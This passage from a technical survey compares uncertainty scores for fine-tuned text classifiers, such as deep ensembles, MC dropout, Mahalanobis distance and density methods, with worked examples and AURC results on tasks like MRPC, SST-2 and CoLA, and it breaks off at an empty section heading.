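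For pruning to help, the individual models must also stay accurate. On SST-2, removing 20% of the weights raised the gain from averaging from 0.55 to 0.81 points, but the single models lost 0.29 points, so the pruned and unpruned ensembles both scored 91.9%. Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar problem on CoLA, MNLI and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). They didn't test whether the pruned ensembles ranked errors better on any task.

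Members can also come from different base models, such as BERT and ELECTRA. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) combined five types of pre-trained language model, whose different designs and pre-training were expected to make them diverse. This takes no more training runs than five copies of one model, but the developer has to tune and maintain five kinds of software, and a weak member can make the averaged prediction worse.

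Models with different designs may still make the same errors. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal representations of various language models and found them most alike on the problems the models got wrong. It recommends choosing ensemble members by how much their outputs differ on inputs of similar difficulty, because differences in representations are a poor guide to differences in errors. Its models solved reasoning problems, so the finding may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers, but a developer can easily count the errors that two candidates share on held-out texts before keeping both.

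### Dropout within an ensemble

An ensemble can also use MC dropout in each member. Seligmann and colleagues explain this using the Bayesian posterior. Several quite different sets of weights may fit the training data well. A deep ensemble finds several of these sets but represents each by a single point, while dropout explores nearby weights around only one. Combining the methods explores nearby weights around several. Five members with ten passes each need 50 passes per text.

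In *Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) tested such combinations on six text datasets, using one-dimensional convolutional networks and pre-trained transformers. Van Landeghem (2024), in *Intelligent Automation for AI-Driven Document Understanding*, counts 28 method variants, five uncertainty measures and five random seeds. According to the 2022 paper, MC dropout, deep ensembles and some extensions of them underestimate uncertainty because each method covers only part of the posterior, as described above, and so misses some of the ways plausible classifiers could disagree.

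The best combination was a deep ensemble whose members use Concrete Dropout, which learns its dropout rate during training. It outperformed the other methods on calibration, on classifying texts from other domains and on recognising classes absent from training, even with fewer members than a plain ensemble. The benchmark also showed that the dropout rate needs tuning for each task, in both single classifiers and ensembles.

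These results are on text, but none of the three tests measures whether a score ranks errors last. The benefit may also be smaller for fine-tuned transformers than for the benchmark as a whole, because the convolutional networks did not all start from the same pre-trained transformer. Pre-trained transformers did very badly at detecting new classes.

Van Landeghem describes an earlier experiment with MC dropout in convolutional text classifiers. The entropy of the prediction detected new classes better than the Bayesian measures, which underestimated uncertainty.

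### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to the members

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki score an ensemble in another way. They treat the members' probabilities for an input as samples from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its parameters are one positive number per label, and their sum, α₀, is large when the lists vary little. If a label's probability has mean μ and variance σ² across the members, the estimate is

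α₀ = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

The method averages this estimate over the labels, multiplies the average by each label's μ to get the individual parameters, and uses the total variance of the resulting distribution as the uncertainty score.

The four predictions for post Y in the dropout example, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, have a mean of 0.6. Their variance is 0.12, because this method divides the squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M. So α₀ is 0.24/0.12 − 1 = 1, and the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of the two labels, is 0.24.

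The same happens with any two-label task. Both labels have the same μ(1 − μ) and the same σ², so they give the same α₀, and the total variance simplifies to 2σ². Whenever the fit exists, the Dirichlet score therefore ranks texts exactly as PV does and shares its weakness with ambiguous posts like post X. The fit fails if all members agree perfectly, or if they disagree so much that α₀ isn't positive. With three or more labels, the estimates of α₀ differ between labels, and averaging them can produce a ranking different from PV's.

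Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested the score on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with seven labels, using 50 networks. They compared it with two evidential classifiers, which are single networks trained to output the Dirichlet parameters directly. They used held-out images to set the threshold for a selective risk of about 10%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies and counts.

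| Classifier | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of errors withheld | Share of correct predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 networks | 80% | 70% | 10.1% | 65% | 21% |
| Evidential, digamma loss | 76% | 63% | 8.7% | 77% | 24% |
| Evidential, exponential version | 75% | 56% | 8.6% | 81% | 32% |

The ensemble had the highest coverage, but it also made the fewest errors before any predictions were withheld. The digamma classifier withheld a much larger share of its own errors and only slightly more of its correct predictions, which suggests that it ranked its predictions at least as well as the ensemble did. The ensemble's higher coverage therefore probably comes more from its labels than from its Dirichlet score. Ranking the same 50 networks' predictions by both SMP and Dirichlet variance would isolate the effect of the score. The ensemble method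 also doesn't save any training, since even its smallest ensembles had five networks.

### Checkpoints and shared weights

In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) builds an ensemble from the checkpoints of a single training run, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The method measures how unstable a prediction was across these checkpoints. Suppose six checkpoints label one post harmless, toxic, toxic, toxic, toxic, toxic, and label a second post toxic, harmless, toxic, harmless, harmless, toxic. Both posts end up labeled toxic, but the second post's label kept changing until the last checkpoint, so it gets the higher uncertainty score. Rabanser reports state-of-the-art selective prediction without having to train several models, as a deep ensemble requires. The operator still has to store the checkpoints and run each text through all of them.

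Rabanser's experiments cover images, numerical prediction and time series, so the method's value for text is uncertain. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes only a few passes over the training data, so the method has little training history to use. The checkpoints also all come from a single run that starts from one set of pre-trained weights. Comparing them could still identify texts whose predicted labels were slow to settle, but is unlikely to expose an error that the pre-trained weights make likely from the start.

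Another way to save memory is to train the members together and have them share most of their weights. According to *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), each layer in BatchEnsemble has one shared weight matrix, which each member modifies with its own small adapter. The adapter is two lists of numbers, one for the matrix's rows and one for its columns. For a 768 by 768 matrix, each member therefore needs 1,536 extra numbers instead of 589,824.

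Methods that use fewer resources than a deep ensemble may produce less diverse members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that, on small photographs, BatchEnsemble closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and out-of-domain detection, and did worse than a deep ensemble. On handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and predictions.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) similarly save storage for large language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The developer freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only a small correction to selected matrices, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two narrow matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. Five adapters sharing one base model therefore need little more storage than a single adapted model, although each text still needs five passes. A Bayesian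 version trains one adapter, fits a probability distribution around its weights and samples several adapters from it. As with MC dropout, the sampled models are all variations of a single trained model.

The shared-checkpoint problem is especially severe for adapter ensembles, because their members keep the pre-trained weights frozen and usually start with corrections of zero. The BatchEnsemble results are for images and a different kind of adapter, so they don't show how much LoRA members disagree. A developer can find out by training two adapters with different seeds and comparing their errors on held-out texts. If the errors are nearly the same, training three more adapters will add computation but hardly any information about which predictions to withhold.

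## Density-based scores: distance from the training data

Density-based scores ignore the predicted probabilities and treat a text as uncertain when it lies far from the training texts or in a region where they are sparse. They might therefore catch errors that an ensemble misses because all its members share them, and unfamiliar texts that a softmax score misses because they land far from the boundary between labels. Most work on an already fine-tuned classifier and need only one ordinary pass per text.

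### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) measures how far a point lies from a centre in units of the usual spread in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a score for image classifiers. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested it on fine-tuned transformers. The procedure has five steps:

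1. Run every training text through the fine-tuned classifier, with dropout off, and save its hidden representation h.
2. Average the representations of each class c to get the class centre μ_c.
3. Subtract from each representation the centre of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together.
4. Invert Σ.
5. For a new text, compute the distance to every class centre and keep the smallest.

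The score is

MD(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is a squared distance, but taking the square root would not change the ranking. If the numbers in h are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by the variance of that number and adds up the results. Otherwise, it first rotates the representation to uncorrelated directions (the principal components) and then does the same.

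After step 4 the operator can delete the training texts. For a representation of 768 numbers, the inverted matrix has 589,824 entries and each centre has 768. Khallaf and Sharoff measured about 5.8 seconds per test fold for MD, compared with 1.6 for softmax response (SR) and 21.1 for 20 passes of MC dropout. In their 2023 paper on hybrid scores, Vazhentsev and colleagues reported that a score that includes such a distance adds less than 5% to the time of an ordinary run. One-off work, such as inverting the matrix, may explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

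Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking it to the softmax. If the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c. A softmax layer can also work well on representations that are not Gaussian, so its success doesn't show that the assumption holds. As evidence for the assumption, Lee and colleagues labelled images by their nearest centre and got about the same accuracy as the softmax layer on three datasets.

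### Two centres and five comments

Suppose the hidden representation has only two numbers. Harmless comments centre on (0, 0) and toxic ones on (4, 0), and both classes are equally common. The covariance matrix is diag(1, 0.25), so the first number has a variance of 1 and the second 0.25. The log-odds between the classes are half the difference between the two squared distances, which gives the probabilities in the last column.

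| Position | Squared distance to harmless | Squared distance to toxic | MD | Probability of the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| (−2, 0) | 4 | 36 | 4 | above 0.9999 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0.9997 |
| (2, 2) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |

SR depends on the difference between the two distances, and MD on the smaller of them. Moving a comment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) adds 16 to both distances, so the probability stays at 0.9997 while MD rises from 0 to 16. Fewer than one training comment in 3,000 lies that far out. If the friendly Pidgin greeting landed at (4, 2), the same distance above the toxic centre, the classifier would call it toxic with near certainty. The error would stand under SR, but under MD the comment would go to a moderator.

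MD fails in the opposite way at the midpoint, (2, 0). The two classes are equally likely there, but the MD is only 4, and about 12% of the training comments have a higher one. An operator who withholds the most distant 10% would therefore keep the classifier's label. MD is also 4 at (−2, 0), where the label is almost certainly right, because distance from a centre doesn't depend on whether the comment lies towards the other class or away from it.

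If all incoming comments followed the two Gaussians, the probabilities would be correct, and by Chow's argument SR would give the best possible ranking. MD can improve on SR only because some texts don't come from the distribution the classifier learned, so how much it helps depends on how many of the errors are on those texts.

### Which layer to measure

A distance can be computed from the representation at any layer of a network. Lee and colleagues computed distances at several layers and took a weighted sum. They also shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. The table gives the AUROC for telling photographs of house numbers from the small photographs (CIFAR-10) on which they trained the network.

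| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 |
| MD, last layer | 0.939 |
| MD, last layer, shifted pixels | 0.983 |
| MD, several layers | 0.984 |
| MD, several layers, shifted pixels | 0.991 |

Neither addition carries over easily to selective prediction on text. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be shifted slightly, although their vectors could be. The weights came from a small model trained to separate 1,000 familiar images from 1,000 unfamiliar ones. To find errors, the weights would need to be fitted to held-out errors instead, and an accurate classifier makes few.

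In their text studies, Vazhentsev and colleagues use the layer just before the output. Fine-tuning shapes that layer most strongly around the labels, while earlier layers keep more detail about vocabulary and style. An earlier layer may therefore be more useful for detecting unusual texts but no more useful for detecting wrong labels.

Some transformers have an extra linear layer in the classification head. If that layer is invertible, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) is the same just before and just after it, because the layer's effects on the features and on their covariance matrix cancel out. An activation function after the layer does change the distance.

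Fine-tuning itself matters a great deal. Podolskiy and colleagues studied requests to dialogue systems, where the classifier must recognise known intents and reject everything else. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the requests formed tight clusters around their class centres, and the centres were nearly at right angles to each other. MD separated known from unknown requests better than the softmax probability on every dataset. On the dataset with the most intents (150), MD had an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.971 for the softmax. With a convolutional network on another dataset, MD did worse than the softmax (0.87 against 0.94), so how well the distance works depends on the representation.

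RoBERTa also accepted "read my friend's text message" as a known intent, although none covered it, because one of the intents was sending a text message. Unfamiliar texts that resemble familiar ones are hard to detect with any distance-based score.

### Too many dimensions, too few texts

A covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries. If the training set has 500 texts and two labels, the matrix has zero variance in at least 270 directions and therefore no inverse. A developer can use a pseudo-inverse instead, but it ignores those directions, and a new text may differ from the training texts along them.

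Having more texts than dimensions doesn't guarantee accurate variance estimates. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and the training set has 1,000 texts, random-matrix theory predicts estimates from about 0.015 to 3.5. MD divides squared differences by these estimates, so it exaggerates them about 65 times in the worst direction. With 10,000 texts the estimates run from 0.52 to 1.63, which is much less harmful.

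Shrinkage pulls the estimates towards their average:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ) Σ + λ v I

Here *v* is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a small training set gives the estimate diag(1, 0.01) when the true matrix is diag(1, 0.25). A text at (0, 0.5) then has a squared distance of 25 from the origin instead of the correct 1. With λ = 0.1, the second variance becomes 0.06 and the squared distance falls to 4.2. At λ = 1, the formula ranks texts by Euclidean distance.

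Too much shrinkage would remove the useful signal, which often lies in the directions with little variance. When Podolskiy and colleagues split the distance into principal components, the components with the least variance distinguished the unknown requests. Euclidean distance did far worse than MD. A developer should therefore choose λ by measuring AURC on held-out texts.

Podolskiy and colleagues tested two other variants. The partial distance sums only the components with less variance. The marginal distance replaces the class centres with a single centre for all training texts, and its performance dropped less than the others' when they reduced the training data. Both are reasonable for detecting unknown requests, but the marginal distance is risky for selective prediction. In the two-centre example, the centre of all comments is (2, 0), so the comment with a 50% chance of error gets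 a distance of zero, the safest possible score.

Imbalanced labels cause a related problem. If 250 of 10,000 training comments are toxic, the shared covariance almost entirely reflects the harmless comments, and the toxic class may have a quite different shape.

### Feature collapse and spectral normalisation

No distance score can detect an unfamiliar text that the network maps close to its training texts. For example, if the network places the Pidgin greeting at (4, 0), its MD is zero. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) call this feature collapse in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They suggest that Lee and colleagues needed to use several layers and shift pixels because training had not prevented feature collapse.

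The remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs, the distance between their representations should be at least K₁ and at most K₂ times the distance between the inputs, with both constants above zero. This is the bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from changing the representation too much.

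Residual networks, a common design for images, have a simple way to satisfy it. Each block adds a correction g(h) to its input h. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1, the block's outputs are between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times as far apart as its inputs. With α = 0.9, the block can shrink a distance to a tenth of its original size, but no further.

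Spectral normalisation limits α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. During training, the software estimates this norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, then divides the matrix by this estimate. For example, diag(3, 0.5) has a spectral norm of 3, so it becomes about diag(1, 0.17).

In their 2022 comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues applied this normalisation only to the linear layer in the transformer's classification head and computed MD from that layer's output. They point out that the guarantee for residual networks doesn't hold in general for transformers. Self-attention multiplies token vectors by each other to decide how much information passes between them. How strongly its output reacts to a change therefore depends on the size of those vectors as well as on the weights, so limiting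 the weight matrices does not keep α below 1.

The guarantee also fails within the normalised layer. That layer has no residual connection, so the spectral norm limits how much it can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0) has a spectral norm of 1 but sets the second coordinate of its input to zero. A single layer at the end also cannot recover differences that earlier layers have removed.

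Dividing the matrix by its norm after training would change nothing either, since MD cancels any rescaling. All the benefit must come from how normalisation affects training. Vazhentsev and colleagues found a slightly lower average AURC with normalisation on their three text classification tasks, so normalisation seems worth trying, but the bi-Lipschitz theory doesn't explain the gain.

### A Gaussian process as the output layer

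The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds distance from the training data into the classifier. It replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictive variance grows with that distance. An exact Gaussian process compares each new text with every training text, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP instead passes the hidden representation through a fixed set of random cosine functions, which approximates those comparisons and lets the developer train the whole network together. With transformers, Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation only to the layer just before the output.

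The variance then lowers the confidence. A common approximation divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8), where v is their variance. Suppose the greeting has a logit gap of 6, which normally gives a probability of 0.998. If the gap's variance is 20, the division reduces the gap to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88. Unlike temperature scaling, SNGP divides each text's logits by a different number, so it can change how predictions rank by confidence even with two labels.

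SNGP must be built into the network before training, which is a disadvantage for a developer who already has a working classifier. Mukhoti and colleagues add that its final score mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity and can't be used to separate them. This isn't a problem for selective prediction, where both kinds of uncertainty should send a text to a person. However, SNGP had a higher (worse) AURC than plain MD on all three text tasks in the 2022 comparison.

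### One Gaussian per class

Mukhoti and colleagues found that the special output layer was unnecessary for images if the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), fits one Gaussian to each class after training, with its own centre and its own covariance matrix. The density at a text is the sum of the class densities, each weighted by how common the class is:

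q(h) = Σ_c P(c) × N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

Low density means high uncertainty, so the score is −log q(h). The 2023 paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues and their 2025 medical study both give the density itself as the uncertainty score, which would rank texts in reverse order. Anyone who implements DDU from those formulas has to reverse the sign.

In a single pass, DDU separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks.

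Separate covariance matrices address a fault in MD, because classes often differ in shape, but they need much more data. With 20 labels and 500 texts per label, a shared matrix can use all 10,000 texts, which is enough for 768 dimensions, while each separate matrix can use only 500. None of the 20 separate matrices can therefore be inverted without shrinkage or some other correction.

DDU can also rate an ambiguous input as less uncertain than a clear one. In the two-centre example, both classes contribute to the density at (2, 0), where the two labels are equally likely. Only one class contributes noticeably at (−2, 0), where the label is almost certain. The uncertainty scores are therefore 3.14 at the first point and 3.84 at the second. Mukhoti and colleagues use the density only to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they use softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones.

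### Mislabelled texts in the training data

Robust density estimation (RDE), which Yoo and colleagues proposed in 2022, also gives every class its own covariance matrix, but it deals with outliers and the number of dimensions. It first reduces each representation to fewer numbers with kernel principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the straight directions along which the data vary most. Kernel PCA can follow curved ones because it works from the similarities between pairs of texts. Texts very far from all the training data have similarities close to zero with every training text, so they all end up near the same point, and RDE may not rank them well against each other.

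RDE then estimates the centre and covariance of each class with the minimum covariance determinant. This method searches for the fixed-size subset of the texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact one, and ignores the other texts.

For example, a class might contain six texts, each represented by one number. Five have the values −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the sixth, which an annotator mislabelled, has the value 5. All six together have a mean of 0.83 and a variance of 3.5, so a new text at 1 has a squared distance of only 0.008 and looks ordinary. The most compact five have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.02, which gives the same new text a squared distance of 50.

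### Classes with more than one cluster

A single Gaussian describes a class badly if its texts form several groups. Suppose 99% of harmless comments centre on 0 with a variance of 1, and the remaining 1%, all in Pidgin, lie at 10. The whole class then has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 2.0. A new Pidgin comment at 10 has a squared distance of 49, so MD still flags it, although the training data contain many similar comments. Methods that use only nearby training texts avoid this problem.

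Nonparametric uncertainty quantification (NUQ), from Kotelevskii and colleagues in 2022, weights every training text by its closeness to the new one. The weighted share of each label among them gives a probability, and the total weight gives a density. Apart from constants, the score for epistemic uncertainty is

√(largest label variance / density)

If a label has a local share of p, its variance is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for a text whose neighbours are split evenly and 0.02 for one whose neighbours are 98% harmless. Moving from the 98% case to an even split raises the score as much as a thirteenfold drop in density. NUQ needs the training representations at prediction time, which take up about 300 megabytes for 100,000 texts, and it requires choosing how quickly the weights fall with distance.

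Two older methods for finding anomalies also work on hidden representations, and neither needs labels. The local outlier factor, from 2000, compares the density around a text with the density around its nearest neighbours. If a text lies on average 2 units from its neighbours, and those neighbours lie on average 0.5 units from their own, the factor is roughly 4. If the neighbours also lie 2 units from their own, the factor is about 1 and the text is normal for its region. The method therefore adjusts for how tightly packed each class or cluster is, which a single distance threshold does not.

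The isolation forest, from 2008, uses random trees instead of distances. Each tree repeatedly picks one number of the representation and cuts the data at a random value. A text that ends up alone after few cuts is unusual. If 99 texts have values between 0 and 1 and one has the value 10, the first cut isolates that one at least 90% of the time. Cutting one number at a time is fast and avoids inverting a matrix, but it can overlook a text that is unusual only in its combination of values.

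Khallaf and Sharoff tested both methods on their simple and complex sentences. The isolation forest separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of about 0.73 in Arabic, 0.74 in Russian and 0.67 in Hindi. This was often the best or nearly the best result, but the isolation forest was unstable across languages, and both methods became erratic when the domain changed. The isolation forest uses neither labels nor probabilities, so many of the errors must have been on atypical sentences. When Khallaf and Sharoff inspected the most uncertain errors, they found long sentences with several clauses, dense punctuation and unusual vocabulary, which is consistent with this.

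### Whether distances measure only epistemic uncertainty

Vazhentsev and colleagues claimed in 2023 that distances reflect unfamiliarity rather than ambiguity. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, who added deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits to a standard digit dataset and trained a network on the mixture. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but the densities of the two groups overlapped. When they trained on larger shares of the data, the density at the test digits rose while the entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected result if low density reflects a lack of data and high entropy reflects ambiguity.

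On images, the ranking of methods also differs between the two tasks. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on a large collection of photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive in selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from other sources.

RDE fits the claim less closely, because it ranked errors well on several ambiguous text datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to its separate covariance matrices, which they say make it suitable for identifying decision boundaries. In a one-dimensional example of how that could work, harmless comments have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and toxic ones have a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.25. Both are equally common, so the shared variance is 0.625. The two labels are equally likely at 2.58.

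| Position | Squared distance, shared variance | Squared distance, separate variances |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 2.58 (the boundary) | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| −2.58 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

With a shared variance, the distance score between the two classes peaks at their midpoint and is only half as large at the real boundary. Separate variances put the peak almost exactly where the labels are most doubtful. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the score is just as high at −2.58, where the comment is almost certainly harmless. DDU also has separate covariance matrices, yet it did much worse than SR on one of the toxicity datasets. And in the paper's illustration, with two interlocking crescents of points, RDE assigns low uncertainty to the gap between the classes. RDE's other feature, the minimum covariance determinant, may matter more. If it leaves out the ambiguous texts at the edge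 of each class, the remaining clusters are tighter and the boundary lies further outside them.

Tight clusters could have the same effect on plain MD. Halfway between two centres, the squared distance to each is a quarter of the squared distance between them, plus the ordinary variation in all other directions. With 768 dimensions, a typical text has an MD of about 768, give or take 39. If the centres are a squared distance of 16 apart, as in the two-centre example, being at the midpoint adds only 4, too little to stand out from the ordinary spread of 39. If they are 1,600 apart, it adds 400, and MD flags the ambiguous text as surely as SR does. Strong fine-tuning on clean labels pulls the classes apart like this. Divided labels reduce this separation, because many training texts then have to lie between the centres, which widens the covariance that MD divides by.

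## Head-to-head results on standard English tasks

In 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues compared all four families of scores on three English tasks. MC dropout, deep ensembles and the Mahalanobis distance (MD) ranked errors better than softmax response (SR), and MD needed only one pass per text. Gains over SR were smaller in other comparisons, and in one of them MC dropout did worse than SR.

The results still matter because fine-tuned classifiers remain a sensible choice for this work. In *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of medical device reports, fine-tuned models were the most reliable for selective prediction, ahead of language models that only received instructions.

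### Three tasks and two base models

The tasks were MRPC (paraphrases), SST-2 (film reviews) and CoLA (grammar). Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on 10% of SST-2's 67,300 examples to imitate a project with few labels. Their base models were two successors to BERT, ELECTRA (110 million parameters) and DeBERTa (138 million). For each task, they looked for the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training data, then trained on all of that data with six random seeds.

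MC dropout used 20 passes with every dropout layer on, at a rate of 0.1. Each ensemble had five members, each trained on a random 90% of the training data. All three tasks have two labels, so SR, margin and entropy rank the texts identically and share one row below. The values are AURC, computed as a sum of selective risks, so lower is better and values are comparable only within a column.

| Score | ELECTRA, MRPC | ELECTRA, SST-2 | ELECTRA, CoLA | DeBERTa, MRPC | DeBERTa, SST-2 | DeBERTa, CoLA |
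|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 64.1 |
| MC dropout, SMP | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 55.2 |
| Ensemble, SMP | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 58.0 |
| MD | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| MD, spectral normalisation | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 52.5 |

The test sets were the public validation sets, with 408 examples for MRPC, 872 for SST-2 and 1,043 for CoLA. For ELECTRA on MRPC, the mean selective risk is 0.055 with softmax response and 0.033 with spectrally normalised Mahalanobis distance.

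SR comes last in every column, and MD with spectral normalisation always beats both plain MD and MC dropout. With both base models, the ensemble beats MC dropout on MRPC and SST-2 but loses to it on CoLA. Normalised MD leads on CoLA with both models, but the leader on MRPC and SST-2 depends on the model. The ensemble leads on MRPC with ELECTRA and on SST-2 with DeBERTa, and normalised MD leads in the other two cases.

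Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested a computationally demanding method from 2020 that combines MD with MC dropout and trains partly on blends of two examples. With ELECTRA it scored 12.7, 11.2 and 39.2, better than every row of the table. With DeBERTa, normalised MD beat it on all three tasks.

The ranking changed on a fourth task, named entity recognition, where the classifier gives every word one of nine labels that mark names of people, places and so on. With ELECTRA, the ensemble had an AURC of 4.2, MC dropout 6.0, SR 6.1 and plain MD 10.3. With DeBERTa, the ensemble was again best, at 3.2, but MD (4.8) was slightly better than SR (5.3). Most words in a news story aren't part of a name, so the covariance matrix that MD uses mainly describes the label for those words. This may have hurt MD with ELECTRA, but it doesn't explain why MD did better with DeBERTa.

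### Averages and disagreement

How an ensemble's five predictions are combined into one score matters as much as the choice of method. On MRPC with ELECTRA, the ensemble scores 13.0 with SMP, which uses the average prediction, and 20.7 with probability variance (PV), which uses only the disagreement between predictions. PV is nearly as bad there as SR from a single classifier (22.3). On CoLA, PV from five classifiers (50.2) is no better than SR from one (49.5). DeBERTa shows the same pattern, with 18.8 against 14.3 on MRPC and 64.8 against 58.0 on CoLA. On SST-2, SMP and PV tie with ELECTRA, and SMP is ahead with DeBERTa.

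On MRPC with ELECTRA, PV probably ranks a few errors among its most certain predictions. Its AURC, which gives extra weight to such errors, is 59% higher than SMP's, while its reversed pair proportion is only 25% higher (2.10 against 1.68). Ambiguous sentence pairs on which all five members agree would have this effect.

The choice between SMP and PV made less difference for MC dropout, whose 20 passes give a less noisy variance estimate than an ensemble's five members do. With ELECTRA, the two scores differed by at most 1.4 on any of the three tasks, and PV was slightly ahead on two.

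### Two training penalties

Vazhentsev and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with two penalties that should make the scores more useful. The first comes from Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, and the 2022 comparison calls it the confident error regulariser. It looks at each small batch of training examples and pairs every wrong prediction with every right one:

penalty = Σ max(0, confidence of the wrong prediction − confidence of the right one)²

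Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this sum. Suppose a batch contains a wrong prediction with confidence 0.95 and two right ones with confidences 0.70 and 0.99. Pairing the wrong prediction with the 0.70 one adds (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625 to the sum. Pairing it with the 0.99 one adds nothing, because the right prediction already has the higher confidence. Training therefore pushes the confidence of the wrong prediction down and that of the 0.70 one up.

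Xin and colleagues' version of the penalty is the better one to implement, because the 2022 paper defines the error indicator backwards. As printed, the 2022 formula would penalize a classifier for being more confident when it is right.

A classifier that has learned nearly all its training labels makes few errors in any batch, so the penalty has few errors to use. Xin and colleagues therefore also tried a version that averages each example's errors over training so far and compares the hardest 20% of a batch with the rest. Neither version was consistently better.

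Metric regularisation, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, works on the hidden representations instead of the probabilities. It adds the average squared distance between texts with the same label to the training loss, so training pulls them together. For texts with different labels, it adds the amount by which their squared distance falls short of a margin. With a margin of 1, a toxic and a harmless comment at a squared distance of 0.4 add 0.6, and a pair at 1.5 adds nothing. The resulting tight, well-separated clusters should help MD detect ambiguous texts.

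With ELECTRA on MRPC, the confident-error penalty lowered SR's AURC from 22.3 to 14.6, closing 87% of its gap with normalised MD without adding computation at inference. More accurate predictions explain little of the improvement, since accuracy on held-out training data rose by only 0.4 points.

The same penalty helped less with DeBERTa, lowering SR's AURC on MRPC only from 19.4 to 17.5. On CoLA it made SR worse with both base models, raising its AURC from 49.5 to 57.0 and from 64.1 to 71.3. Part of the gain on MRPC may come from the training settings rather than the penalty, because Vazhentsev and colleagues chose them separately for each variant. They trained the ordinary ELECTRA classifier for 12 epochs (passes over the training data) and the penalised one for seven.

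The table below puts SR next to MD for each way of training ELECTRA. Each cell gives SR's AURC and then MD's.

| Training | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.3 / 13.7 | 17.9 / 13.1 | 49.5 / 41.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 18.8 / 13.4 | 19.0 / 11.8 | 81.3 / 40.1 |
| Confident-error penalty | 14.6 / 13.6 | 14.6 / 14.1 | 57.0 / 42.5 |
| Metric regularisation | 18.4 / 13.9 | 16.9 / 12.0 | 44.5 / 40.3 |

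MD beats SR in every cell, and its results vary much less. On MRPC, MD ranges from 13.4 to 13.9 and SR from 14.6 to 22.3; on CoLA, MD ranges from 40.1 to 42.5 and SR from 44.5 to 81.3. Where the confident-error penalty worked, MD's advantage on MRPC and SST-2 nearly vanished. The size of MD's advantage therefore depends mostly on how well the training suited SR.

The 81.3 on CoLA suggests that retraining a classifier can make its softmax scores less reliable. The normalised classifier was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on held-out training data (87.6% against 88.0%), so its labels were probably about as good, but its softmax probabilities ranked them far worse. Normalisation may not be the cause, because this classifier was also trained for 15 epochs instead of eight and at three times the learning rate. Even so, softmax scores may be a poor fallback for a developer who adopts a normalised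 network to use MD.

### What a reviewer gains

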